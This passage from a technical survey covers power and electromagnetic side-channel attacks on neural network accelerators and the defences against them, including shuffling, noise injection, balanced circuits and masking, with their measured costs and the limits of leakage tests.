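In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues extended image reconstruction from FPGA circuits that researchers built themselves to a commercial ASIC, Google's Edge TPU. They also combined profiling with a generative neural network, but measured EM emissions outside the chip. They reconstructed images from several network architectures. Meyers is one of the four authors, so the paper is not independent confirmation of the thesis.

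### Protected against whom, and for which secret

Anyone who claims that parallelism protects an accelerator has to specify which secret it protects. Brosch and colleagues concluded that large broadcast arrays resist whole-chip power analysis, but this applies only to the weights. Their experiments did not examine layer types or image content.

How much a leak of the architecture or inputs matters depends on the owner. A hospital that analyzes scans with a public network has no secret weights, but it needs to protect the scans. A company that trains a standard architecture on expensive data mainly needs to protect the weights. It loses little if a competitor learns only that its network is a ResNet-50. But the leak still helps an attacker who wants the weights, because extracting them normally requires knowing the architecture.

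Gupta and colleagues point out that masking, which splits weights and inputs into random shares, leaves the number and type of layers visible in the trace because the sequence of operations stays the same.

The main practical obstacle to the attacks on architectures and inputs is profiling, which all of them required on the same type of hardware and sometimes on the same device. Profiling is difficult on locked products, but the accelerators in these experiments are easy to obtain. Google sells boards with the Edge TPU, and anyone can download NVDLA and FINN.

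## Defences that weaken or scramble the signal

Parallelism protects weights only in some arrays and often fails to protect architectures and inputs, so designers who need protection have to add it. One approach is masking, which splits each secret value into random shares. Another is hiding, which leaves the values unchanged but alters what an outsider can measure. In *Make Shuffling Great Again*, Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025) write that hiding aims to balance or randomize the leakage so that it no longer depends on the data or the operation. They add that an attacker with enough measurements can generally overcome hiding.

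### Timing and traffic that ignore the data

One exception is the constant-time rule from cryptography, under which the number of clock cycles may depend on the size of the network but not on any weight or input. An array that processes zeros like other numbers follows this rule without added overhead, while a design that skips zeros breaks it.

Fixed latency prevents timing from leaking a layer's weights and inputs. If the layer takes 1,510 cycles whatever their values, an attacker learns nothing more about them by timing it repeatedly. The duration still depends on the layer's size, so timing can reveal part of the architecture. Fixed latency also doesn't prevent leakage through power consumption.

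The same rule applies to memory traffic. An accelerator that writes every output to memory, including the zeros, hides the number of positive sums from an observer, which defeats the weight-recovery attack by Hua, Zhang and Suh. The observer can still see where layers begin and end and how much data passes between them.

Lee and colleagues describe Oblivious RAM, a technique from general-purpose processors that hides the pattern of memory accesses by making the visible sequence independent of the real one. It has a theoretical guarantee but greatly increases memory delays and bandwidth. Designers of neural network accelerators have therefore tried methods with less overhead. One shuffles the memory accesses around the boundary between two layers, and another splits a layer into several smaller ones so that an observer counts too many layers. An accelerator can also disguise the size of a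 layer by issuing dummy requests or keeping part of a result on the chip. *Neural ORAM* presents a defence of this kind whose memory overhead grows more slowly than that of generic Oblivious RAM. Lee and colleagues caution that non-cryptographic defences often lack any theoretical guarantee. These defences protect the architecture from someone watching the memory bus, but not from someone with an antenna, which was all that Kurian and colleagues needed for the Edge TPU.

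### More traces or no leak

Most forms of hiding leave some leakage but make it harder to use. Their strength is usually given as the factor by which they multiply the number of traces an attacker needs.

Suppose 40,000 traces are enough to recover weights from an unprotected accelerator, and an attacker can record 1,000 traces per second. The recording takes 40 seconds. A defence that multiplies the number of traces needed by 100 extends this to a little over an hour, and one that multiplies it by a million extends it to about 15 months. If a defence removes the leak, the measured power is unrelated to the weights, and recording more traces doesn't help.

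A defence that makes an attack many times harder may be enough for the owner, since Puškáč and colleagues point out that a newer and better model will probably replace the stolen one within a few years. However, the weights stay the same for as long as the network is in use, so an attacker can combine traces from different days. Changing the weights means retraining the network, which is expensive, whereas a cryptographic key can be replaced regularly. The added difficulty also applies only to the attack that the designer had in mind, and a better method of analysis can reduce it at once.

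### Shuffling

Correlation power analysis compares the same moment in many traces and assumes that the chip is doing the same operation each time. Shuffling breaks this assumption by performing the operations in a new random order on every run.

If the target operation takes place at the observed moment in only a fraction $p$ of the traces, the correlation of the correct guess shrinks by the factor $p$. The number of traces needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so it rises from $N$ to

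$$N' = \frac{N}{p^2}$$

The number of traces an attacker needs grows with the square of the number of equally likely positions an operation can take, so four positions require 16 times as many traces. AES has 16 S-boxes to shuffle, which gives a factor of 256. Neural networks have many more independent operations, and *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) takes advantage of this in an FPGA accelerator for binary networks. The accelerator computes the 1,024 neurons of a layer in their usual sequence but starts at a random one, so each neuron can fall into any of 1,024 positions. By the same formula, this multiplies the number of traces by about a million. The change added 16 small logic tables and 10 one-bit registers to a design that already had more than 8,700 tables and 7,400 registers.

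A fully random order would allow more arrangements than a random starting point, but the usual unbiased way to generate one discards some random numbers and draws again. This takes a variable amount of time, which could create a timing leak.

The factor of a million depends on the design working sequentially. If an array computed 256 neurons at once, a layer of 1,024 would take only four rounds, and shuffling the rounds would give a factor of 16. Highly parallel hardware therefore leaves less room for shuffling neurons in time, though it could still shuffle the order of the inputs, since the order of additions does not affect a sum.

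*Guarding Machine Learning Hardware* also mentions a general weakness of shuffling, which changes when an operation happens but not how much power it uses. An attacker who analyzes the frequencies in a trace instead of its timing may therefore be able to undo some of the protection.

Some estimates of the benefit of shuffling are far too optimistic. *BlackJack* (Ganesan, Fishkin et al., 2023) assumes that an attacker needs traces for every possible order of operations. A neuron with 64 weights has 64! orders, or about $10^{89}$, so the paper concludes that recovering its weights would take about $4 \times 10^{78}$ years at 1,000 traces per second. But the attacker only needs the target operation to fall in the same position, whatever the order of the others. With 64 positions, this multiplies the number of traces needed by $64^2$, or 4,096. The paper's own attack on an unprotected microcontroller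 needed 100 traces, so the shuffled neuron would need about 410,000, which would take about seven minutes to record at the same rate.

Their design also shuffles the neurons of a layer, which helps much more in large layers. For 128 neurons with 5,670 weights each, the largest dimensions they tested, the same calculation gives more than 1,600 years. Brosch's team, cited by Puškáč and colleagues, had earlier estimated the effort for a small network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons at about 47 million measurements.

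### When the random order leaks

Shuffling works only if the order stays secret. Ganesan and colleagues showed that the usual shuffling program on a microcontroller leaks the order it has just chosen through its power consumption. An attacker who learns the order can put the traces back in sequence, which defeats the protection. To prevent this, they added a small shuffling circuit inside the processor, which increased the chip's area by 2.46 percent, its power consumption by 3.28 percent and the running time by 0.56 percent.

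New circuits cannot be added to existing microcontrollers, so Puškáč and colleagues changed the program instead. They hid its intermediate values with random numbers and avoided the division that had leaked. On an ARM Cortex-M4, the changed program took 4 percent longer than ordinary shuffling for a layer with 100 neurons and 0.49 percent longer for one with 1,000. In their experiments, correlation power analysis no longer recovered the weights.

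All of these defences protect weights. Shuffling within a layer does little to hide the layer's type or size, because the chip still performs the same number of operations. Shuffling may also help protect inputs, and Lee and colleagues describe a chip that shuffles intermediate results for this purpose.

### Added noise

A designer can also hide the signal in noise rather than move it. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a defence that uses a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose output keeps flipping, to draw extra power while the network runs. They call noise injection simple and effective but note that it uses more energy.

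Adding noise is also an inefficient way to increase the number of traces an attacker needs. If the noise multiplies the total variance of the power by $k$, the attacker needs $k$ times as many traces. A hundredfold increase therefore requires power fluctuations ten times as large, and matching the million-fold increase from shuffling would require fluctuations a thousand times as large. The noise must also vary from run to run, because a disturbance identical in every trace does not affect the correlation.

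Noise may protect inputs better than weights. The weights are the same in every run, so an attacker can average the noise away over many runs, but an input such as a hospital scan might be processed only once. Noise offers less protection to the architecture, which affects thousands of clock cycles in the same way and so lets an attacker average the noise away even within one trace.

Cryptographers have the same difficulty. *Backing the Wrong Horse* (2025), a paper on FPGA encryption, describes hiding as attractive for small devices because it adds little overhead, but finds that existing versions don't protect well enough against correlation power analysis. It proposes attaching a protective circuit to selected single bits instead of treating all the bits in a byte the same way.

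### Balanced circuits

Balancing is meant to make the chip draw the same power for all data. In dual-rail logic, every bit travels on two wires, and the circuit sets both to 0 before each step. A 1 then raises the first wire and a 0 raises the second, so exactly one wire switches either way.

Dual-rail circuits are never perfectly balanced, because the two wires in a pair differ slightly in length and surroundings. Dubey and colleagues used dual-rail logic for the sign bit in each adder of their binary network accelerator, which their masking did not fully protect. After 40,000 traces, they could still tell whether this bit was 0 or 1 with 99.99 percent confidence. Unbalanced values in the same circuit leaked after about 200 traces with masking turned off, so balancing made the bit much harder to read but did not stop the leak. Dual-rail logic also does nothing about the current that flows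 when no transistor switches.

A chip that Fang and others presented in 2023 balances power across the whole array instead of on each wire. According to Lee and colleagues, it estimates the power of its PEs with a statistical model and compensates for the variation to keep the total roughly constant. It also shuffles the multiplications in time and among the PEs. Shuffling among PEs is meant to hinder attackers with a fine EM probe, since it would hardly change the chip's total power.

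Ashok (2024) lists a design that appears to be this chip in a comparison of protected accelerators. Correlation power analysis had not recovered its weights after 200 million traces. The leakage test entry is 55 million, apparently the number of traces at which leakage became detectable. If so, the chip still leaked, but no one had used the leak to recover the weights. The protection reduced computing speed per unit of chip area by a factor of 2.27 and energy efficiency by a factor of 1.76.

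### A counter that always counts

Binary networks can be balanced with less overhead. In a digital in-memory accelerator, the memory cells that store the weights also multiply them by the inputs. In a binary network, each product is a single bit, and a counter adds up the ones. An ordinary counter changes state only when it receives a 1, so its power consumption reveals the product.

Mir, El Arrassi and colleagues (2026), in *Make it Darker*, designed a counter that moves every time. When it receives a 0, it alternately counts up and down, so that each pair of zeros cancels out. If the number of zeros is odd, the counter subtracts one at the end. It stores its value in Gray code, a way of writing numbers in which neighbouring values differ in exactly one bit. For the products 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, the two counters behave as follows:

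| Product | Ordinary counter | Flips | Always-counting Gray code counter | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 1 (000 → 001) | 1 | 0 → 1 (000 → 001) | 1 |
| 0 | stays at 1 | 0 | 1 → 2 (001 → 011) | 1 |
| 0 | stays at 1 | 0 | 2 → 1 (011 → 001) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 → 2 (001 → 010) | 2 | 1 → 2 (001 → 011) | 1 |
| 0 | stays at 2 | 0 | 2 → 3 (011 → 010) | 1 |

There were three zeros, so the new counter subtracts one from 3 and gets the correct total of 2. The number of flips is constant, but the number of ones in the stored value still varies. Mir and colleagues argue that this variation reveals little, because either a 0 or a 1 could have caused the change.

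The design also shuffles the order in which the products reach the counter. Mir and colleagues built it on an FPGA and recorded a million traces at 25 MHz. They report that it resisted correlation power analysis and stayed within safe limits in the leakage tests. It used 37 percent more area and 51.2 percent more power than the unprotected version but was just as fast.

A million traces without a successful attack do not show that the leak is gone. For long-term security, Mir and colleagues rely on a calculation that the same order has about a $3.6 \times 10^{-15}$ chance of occurring twice. As in *BlackJack*, this probability is for the order of all the operations. The circuit picks among eight stored products at a time, so a single product has roughly a one-in-eight chance of falling in a given cycle, which corresponds to a factor of only 64. Most of the protection would then have to come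 from the counter.

Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues (2026), in *Periphery-Aware Power Side-Channel Hardening for Digital CIM-BNN Accelerators*, compared several ways of modifying such counters. Combining equalized numbers of ones and flips with duplicated circuitry to even out the power worked better than traditional dual-rail logic. *Securing Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* proposes two more countermeasures for in-memory accelerators. One balances the data path, and the other deals with glitches, the brief unintended switching before a circuit settles.

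This kind of balancing protects the weights, and to some extent the inputs, in the balanced part of the chip. An observer can still see when the counters run and for how long, so the layer sizes remain exposed.

### Parallelism as a deliberate defence

Shared inputs made weights harder to find in the arrays of Li's and Brosch's teams, and designers can share inputs deliberately. In *Defending Side-Channel Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks with Channel-Level Parallelization*, Zhu, Lin and Zhou changed the order in which an FPGA computes a convolutional layer. The original design multiplies one kernel's weights by different inputs in parallel. The new design takes one input at a time and multiplies it by weights from several kernels, each of which produces its own output channel.

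| Design | Network | Correct weights found | Average rank of the correct weight among 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | all three | over 96% | below 1.5 |
| Channel-level, 6 channels | LeNet-5 | about 24% | above 45 |
| Channel-level, 8 to 32 channels | VGG-16 and MobileNet | below 4.5% | 100 to 130 |

Random guessing would find 0.4 percent of the weights and give an average rank of 128.5, so the attack on the two larger networks was close to guessing. LeNet-5 was more vulnerable, probably because its first layer has only six kernels, too few to hide one another well. This fits the measurements by Brosch and colleagues, whose attack failed once about eight PEs shared an input. The abstract's average success rate of 5.46 percent therefore understates the risk to a network with few channels.

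Zhu and colleagues tested only the first convolutional layer of each network, on a small FPGA board in a simulated cloud setting where the attacker shares the chip. The attacker ranked the 256 possible values of each weight. They report no test with a stronger attacker, such as one with a second device for profiling or a probe close to the chip. Profiling broke Li and colleagues' grid, which had also resisted simpler attacks. Zhu and colleagues also do not give the number of traces, so it is unclear whether more traces would have raised the success rate.

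Channel-level parallelism mainly lets wrong weights match the total leakage as well as the correct weight does, whereas noise and shuffling weaken the correct weight's signal. More traces may therefore not help an attacker who guesses one weight at a time. The strength of this defence against other attackers is unknown.

Parallelism protects only the weights. All the channels process the same input, which may make the input easier to recover, and in an experiment by Liu and colleagues the most parallel design revealed an image's class most often. The trace can also reveal the number of channels, as it did when Gupta and colleagues measured NVDLA.

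### A defence that skipped the wrong computations

Neural networks can be defended by leaving out part of the computation, which would make an encryption chip's result useless. A network that ignores a few pixels usually still recognizes the image. *MACPruning* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2025) uses this tolerance to avoid the slowdown that masking and shuffling cause. In the first layer, it randomly skips some of the pixels that matter least to the result, unlike zero-skipping, which depends on the data. The random skipping shifts later operations in time, and the attacker no longer knows which products a running sum contains. In theory, the number of traces needed for an attack grows exponentially.

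In *Double Strike*, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) defeated this defence on an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller. They tested their own implementation of it because Ding and colleagues had not released their program. With the defence on, a standard attack using 50,000 traces recovered only 3 of the 25 important weights they targeted (12 percent). Their new analysis recovered 24 (96 percent) from the same traces, close to the 97 percent that the standard attack recovered from the unprotected network.

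The defence failed because the program chose what to skip based on the importance of the weights. It never skipped the pixels that mattered most, so the most valuable weights received the least randomness. Casalino and colleagues argue that a more careful version of the program would have the same flaw, because the flaw is in this rule.

Casalino and colleagues tested a small network, with five neurons in its first layer, on a processor that performs one MAC at a time. They did not test an array, which would blend the skipped and executed operations of many PEs. But the exponential growth that Ding and colleagues had calculated applied only to attackers who could not tell important pixels from unimportant ones, so parallel hardware would also have to hide that difference to achieve it.

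## Masking accelerators and measuring whether it works

Hiding leaves a chip computing with its real data, so some sign of that data usually remains in the measurements. Masking keeps the real data out of the computation by splitting each value into random numbers, called shares. The chip processes the shares separately and combines them only when it outputs a result. Even a perfect measurement of one share would show only random numbers.

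### Adding up shares

Neuron A had the weights 2, −4 and 1, a bias of 1, and the inputs 3, 1 and 2. Suppose the chip's arithmetic wraps around at 16, as a clock does at 12, so that 19 counts as 3. To mask the input 3, the chip draws a random number from 0 to 15, for example 11, as one share. The other share is 3 − 11 = −8, which counts as 8.

| Weight | Input | Random share | Other share |
|---|---|---|---|
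| 2 | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| −4 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| Weighted sum | 4 | 11 | 9 |
| Sum with bias | 5 | 12 | 9 |

The chip computes the weighted sum once for each column of shares and adds the bias to one of the sums. The results, 12 and 9, add up to 21, which wraps around to 5, the correct answer. Masking therefore requires a second sum and a new random number for each input on every run.

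This scheme protects the weights without splitting them. Correlation power analysis requires known inputs, and the attacker does not know the 11 in the product 2 × 11, which the register contains after the first multiplication. However, Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) point out in *ModuloNET* that the unsplit weights remain a problem if the attacker has profiled the device, and they exclude such attackers from their threat model.

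If a masking subtraction does not wrap around, the sign of the result still depends on the data. In MaskedNet, the first masked neural network accelerator, Dubey and colleagues subtracted a random number from each pixel without wrapping around, with both values ranging from 0 to 255. The difference is positive in about 75 percent of runs for a pixel in the brighter half of that range and in about 25 percent for a darker pixel, so they had to protect the sign with dual-rail logic.

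ModuloNET instead changes the network so that its sums can wrap around at 32,768. This lowered accuracy on handwritten digits from 99.04 to 98.77 percent and on small colour images from 88.60 to 87.83 percent.

### Why signs and carries are expensive

ReLU's output depends on whether a sum is negative. With a wrap-around at 16, the numbers 8 to 15 stand for −8 to −1, so the first of the four bits gives the sign. If neuron B receives the same input shares as neuron A, it ends with the shares 10 and 15. They add up to 25, which wraps around to 9 and stands for −7.

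| Neuron | Shares | Shares in binary | Sum of the last three bits | Carry | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 and 9 | 1100 and 1001 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0 | positive |
| B | 10 and 15 | 1010 and 1111 | 2 + 7 = 9 | 1 | negative |

All four shares begin with a 1, so the two neurons cannot be told apart by their first bits alone. The difference comes from the carry, which depends on every lower bit of both shares. The chip has to compute this carry without adding the shares.

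To do this, designers use Boolean masking, which splits each bit into two random bits. The secret bit $a$ equals $a_0 \oplus a_1$, where $\oplus$ (exclusive or, XOR) gives 1 if its two inputs differ. XOR is as cheap on Boolean shares as addition is on arithmetic ones. But a carry also needs AND, which is multiplication of single bits:

$$a\,b = (a_0 \oplus a_1)(b_0 \oplus b_1) = a_0b_0 \oplus a_0b_1 \oplus a_1b_0 \oplus a_1b_1$$

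XORing the first two products gives $a_0(b_0 \oplus b_1) = a_0b$, which equals the secret $b$ whenever $a_0$ is 1. A masked gate therefore starts by XORing in a fresh random bit, and it XORs the same bit into its other output share so that the two copies cancel when the shares are combined.

Computing the carry at each bit position takes three such gates. Dubey and colleagues report that a fully Boolean-masked 15-bit adder uses 716 logic tables and 788 one-bit registers, and needs 45 fresh random bits per addition. An ordinary FPGA adder needs about one logic table per bit.

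Masked adders are also slow. The first version in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* took 100 cycles to add two 20-bit numbers, and a running sum cannot continue until the previous addition finishes. The design used the waiting time to work on 101 neurons in turn, so the whole network took only 3 percent longer. But the storage and control logic for 101 unfinished sums took up more than half of the design's lookup tables. A different adder that finished in about 30 cycles reduced this part to a third.

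Assael and Elbaz-Vincent note in *Provably Secure and Area-Efficient Modular Addition over Boolean Shares* that masking is efficient for addition or bitwise logic alone but much less efficient when the two alternate. A neural network alternates between them in every layer, computing a sum and then applying an activation function. ModuloNET uses arithmetic shares for the sums and Boolean shares for the activation functions, with special circuits that convert one kind into the other.

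### Glitches and threshold implementations

The random bit in a masked AND gate protects the secret only if it arrives in time. Signals take different routes through a chip, so the products $a_0b_0$ and $a_0b_1$ may reach the next gate before the random bit does. That gate then briefly outputs $a_0b$ before settling on the correct value. This glitch does not affect the result, but the power it uses depends on the secret.

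One remedy is to put registers in front of the gates so that their input signals arrive together. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware* also describes a design that omits these registers and packs each masked gate into a single logic table. This design needed 2.7 times fewer tables, but it showed leakage after about 270,000 traces.

A threshold implementation tolerates glitches instead of preventing them. It splits every secret into at least three shares and builds each part of the circuit so that it never receives all the shares of any secret. A basic AND gate of this type computes three output shares:

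$$\begin{aligned} p_1 &= a_2b_2 \oplus a_2b_3 \oplus a_3b_2 \\ p_2 &= a_3b_3 \oplus a_3b_1 \oplus a_1b_3 \\ p_3 &= a_1b_1 \oplus a_1b_2 \oplus a_2b_1 \end{aligned}$$

Together, the three lines contain all nine products of the shares of $a$ and $b$, so their XOR is $ab$. The circuit for $p_1$ is not connected to $a_1$ or $b_1$. It cannot reveal $a$ or $b$, whatever order its signals arrive in, because two of the three shares are random numbers without the third. The gate still needs fresh random bits to keep its output shares evenly distributed for the next gate.

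Maji's *Attacking & Defending Embedded Neural Network Implementations against Power Side-Channel Attacks* presents an MIT chip that uses this method for its whole neural network. ModuloNET uses domain-oriented masking, which takes fewer resources and needs only two shares. Each share has its own half of the circuit. The circuit adds a random bit to any product that mixes the shares, then holds the result in a register before using it. Google's OpenTitan, a design for security chips, also uses domain-oriented masking.

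### What the published designs cost

| Design | Shares | Added hardware | Running time | Largest test without first-order leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet (binary network) | 2, arithmetic for sums | 2.7× logic tables, 1.8× registers | 2.3× | attack with 100,000 traces |
| *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware* (binary network) | 2, Boolean | 4.7–5.4× logic tables, 6.6–6.8× registers | 1.03× | t-test with 2 million traces |
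| ModuloNET (binary network) | 2, arithmetic and Boolean | 3× logic tables, 4.5× registers | about the same | t-test with 1 million traces per group |
| MIT chip (weights of several bits) | 3, Boolean | 64% more area | 1.4× | t-test with 2 million traces |

The abstract of MaskedNet gives overheads of 2.8 times for latency and 2.3 times for area, but it seems to have swapped the two figures. In the paper's detailed results, latency rises from 3,192 to 7,248 clock cycles, or 2.3 times, and the design uses 2.7 times as many logic tables. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware* reports area-delay overheads of 5.4 and 4.7, but these are the ratios of logic tables alone.

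The MIT chip's 64 percent is not directly comparable with the higher FPGA figures because it includes memory and they do not. The chip's energy use shows the overhead of masking more clearly. According to Maji, one MAC takes 11.5 picojoules with masking and 2.1 without, and *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures* reports the same 5.5-fold increase.

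Running times also depend on the workload. For a sequence of 50 MACs, Maji lists an overhead of 101 times for the first Boolean-masked FPGA design and 1.4 times for the MIT chip. The FPGA design is almost as fast as its unprotected version only when it has 101 neurons to process in turn.

Designers can also mask only part of a network. *Hardware-Software Co-design for Side-Channel Protected Neural Network Inference*, by Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, describes a coprocessor that lets programmers turn masking on or off for each layer. This is useful if a company has retrained only the last layers of a public network, since the other weights are already public. A small network took 10,150 cycles with all layers masked and 4,997 with none masked.

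Ordinary processors can run masked programs without new hardware, but much more slowly than dedicated hardware can. The coprocessor's designers estimate that masked software on a microcontroller would need about 20 million cycles to run a network that their design could process in fewer than half a million. *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* reports that its masked software runs 2 to 5 times slower than unmasked software. In *ARMOR*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) made masked software for binary networks 42 percent faster than earlier versions by redesigning the activation function and the step that chooses the final class.

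### Networks with eight-bit weights

All the FPGA designs in the table run binary networks, in which multiplying by a weight only means keeping or reversing a number's sign. Most commercial accelerators use eight-bit weights, which take more resources to mask.

A proposed extension of the coprocessor's method to networks with eight-bit weights would multiply each of the two input shares by the weight and add up the products for each share separately. For ReLU, the chip would convert the sum to Boolean shares and use masked AND gates to combine the inverted sign bit with every other bit, so that a negative sum becomes zero. The paper reports no measurements of this version.

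Masking each multiplication would take roughly seven times as many single-bit products in an array with 32-bit running sums, such as Brosch and colleagues'. An ordinary PE multiplies an eight-bit input by an eight-bit weight, which takes 8 × 8 = 64 single-bit products. A random share has to range over all the values that a running sum can take, so each share in such an array has 32 bits. Multiplying a share by an eight-bit weight and keeping the lowest 32 bits takes 228 single-bit products, so the two shares need 456. A shorter running sum would reduce this number, but it must still be long enough to hold the network's largest sums.

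The MIT chip processes weights of several bits and protects both the weights and the inputs. It also defends the inputs against horizontal attacks, which compare many operations within a single trace. Designs that protect only the weights can leave inputs exposed. The FPGA designs exceeded the leakage test's limit of 4.5 while loading the input image, which their designers accepted because they were not trying to protect the image.

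### What a passed test establishes

If a design passes a leakage test with a million fixed-input traces and a million random-input traces, the average power of the two groups differs by less than about 0.6 percent of the standard deviation of single readings. In Kocher and colleagues' smart card experiment, the difference was half the standard deviation. A pass therefore rules out only a large leak in the averages.

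A failed attack sets a similar limit. If correlation power analysis finds nothing in a million traces, the correct guess probably has a correlation below about 0.004. This limit applies only to the testers' leakage model, so an attacker with a better model might find a higher correlation in the same traces.

The signal can also be too weak for a test to detect. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware* tested a single masked AND gate with 10 million traces and did not detect the leak that a two-share gate must have in the variance of its power consumption. When 32 copies of the gate were placed on the chip and given the same inputs, the leak was obvious with 500,000 traces. Parallel hardware made the leak easier to find here because every copy did the same thing.

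Testers often choose the number of traces according to how much time they have. Recording two million traces of the complete network took a week and produced 28 terabytes of data, and computing one set of $t$ values took three more days. At that rate, recording the 100 million traces that researchers have used to test encryption chips would take about a year.

Long traces can also exceed the limit of 4.5 by chance. Without any leak, a value exceeds it about seven times in a million, so a trace with 15 million independent readings would exceed it about a hundred times. Neighbouring readings resemble one another, which reduces the number. Testers can repeat the measurement and check whether the same moments exceed the limit again.

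#### Combining the shares

All the tests in the table check for first-order leakage, in which the average power depends on a secret. An attacker can also measure how widely the power varies. Suppose a chip processes both shares of a bit at once and its power equals the number of ones.

| Secret bit | Possible shares | Power | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0, or 1 and 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
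| 1 | 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | always 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average is the same for both secrets, so a first-order test finds nothing. But the variance differs, and a second-order attack uses this difference. Dubey and colleagues' second-order attack on MaskedNet's activation function succeeded with about 3,700 traces, although first-order attacks had failed with 100,000. They ran it to check that their measurements were good enough, and they claimed only first-order security for the design.

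Shuffling also makes second-order attacks harder. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware* reports that its shuffled version withstood at least 3 million traces in a second-order test. Splitting each secret into more shares would also help, but it would add more overhead.

The coprocessor's designers state that a design passing the $t$-test also resists correlation attacks. This holds only for attacks that compare averages in the same traces, and not for second-order attacks, profiling, or a probe held close to the chip.

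#### Outside the tested conditions

Mathematical proofs can cover attacks that would take too long to test. For the masked parts of ModuloNET that are specific to neural networks, a proof shows that an attacker who observes any one wire, including all the glitches that reach it, learns nothing about the secret. The proof for the circuits that convert between arithmetic and Boolean shares does not cover glitches. The proof for the weighted sum also assumes that the attacker cannot observe the circuit that creates the shares.

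These proofs assume that the leakage of one share does not depend on the other, and heat can break this assumption. In *Bake It Till You Make It*, Mehta, Hashemi and colleagues (2024) heated an FPGA running ModuloNET by feeding it inputs that kept its own memory blocks switching. This produced exploitable first-order leakage, although the design had passed its tests and the circuit was unchanged. Heating the chip from outside had a similar effect.

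Masking also leaves the architecture visible, as Gupta and colleagues had predicted. The two hidden layers appeared as separate bands in the power traces of the masked coprocessor. The bands were higher than without masking because the random number generators and additional circuits used more power.

How many traces a design has to withstand depends on how else an attacker could extract the network. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware* argues that resisting a few million traces is enough for small networks, because an attacker can extract similar networks with a few million queries, using only the inputs and outputs. This benchmark is reasonable if the owner cannot prevent such queries, but it does not apply to a device that limits them or hides its detailed outputs.

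### Masking a large array

Apart from MaskedNet, the FPGA designs in the table perform only about one addition per clock cycle. Dubey and Aysu write in *A Full-Stack Approach for Side-Channel Secure ML Hardware* that their method could extend to more parallel designs, but they chose a serial one to fit everything on the FPGA. The overhead of a masked 256 × 256 array must therefore be calculated.

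Masking needs fresh random numbers, and generating them can take a lot of logic. In the shuffled version of the design in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware*, the random number generators used 3,112 lookup tables to serve a single adder, while the entire unprotected design used 1,833. If each of 65,536 PEs contained a Boolean-masked 15-bit adder, the array would need nearly 3 million fresh random bits per cycle. Trivium, which several of these designs use to generate random bits, produces up to 64 bits per cycle in its usual fast form, so the array would need about 46,000 copies of it.

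Arithmetic masking needs far fewer random numbers, because it uses them only to split the inputs and at the activation function. An array with 256 columns finishes at most 256 sums per cycle, so it needs about 256 masked activation circuits instead of 65,536 masked adders. It still has to do every MAC twice. In a broadcast array, all the PEs could share one pair of input shares, but their computations would then depend on the same random numbers. The published tests and proofs do not show how safe this would be in a large array.

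Energy is a second problem. If a 256 × 256 array ran at the MIT chip's top speed of 125 MHz and used the same energy per MAC, it would draw about 17 watts without masking and 94 watts with it. A data center could supply 94 watts, but a camera or a drone could not.

Parallelism can also make masking more effective. In the two-share example, a second-order attacker has to detect a difference in variance against the noise from all the other PEs, and the number of traces needed grows with the square of the noise variance. If every PE uses its own random shares, going from 16 to 256 PEs multiplies the noise variance by 17 and the number of traces by 17², or 289. Without masking, and with independent inputs, the same change would multiply the number of traces by only about 16. An attacker with a local probe would face less noise, and PEs that share their random numbers would not provide independent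 noise.

Designers cannot add masking to chips that are already on sale. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) point out in *No TPU Left Behind* that the Edge TPU supports neither custom instructions nor data-dependent decisions. They instead train several versions of each layer's weights, and the device picks one at random for each run. When the versions differed strongly, the $t$ value fell below 4.5 for most of a network, and accuracy changed by less than 1 percent.

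This defence works more like shuffling than like masking, because the chip still computes with real weights. Ten layers with four versions each allow about a million combinations. But the versions of a layer are interchangeable by design, so an attacker needs only one version of each layer to copy the network.
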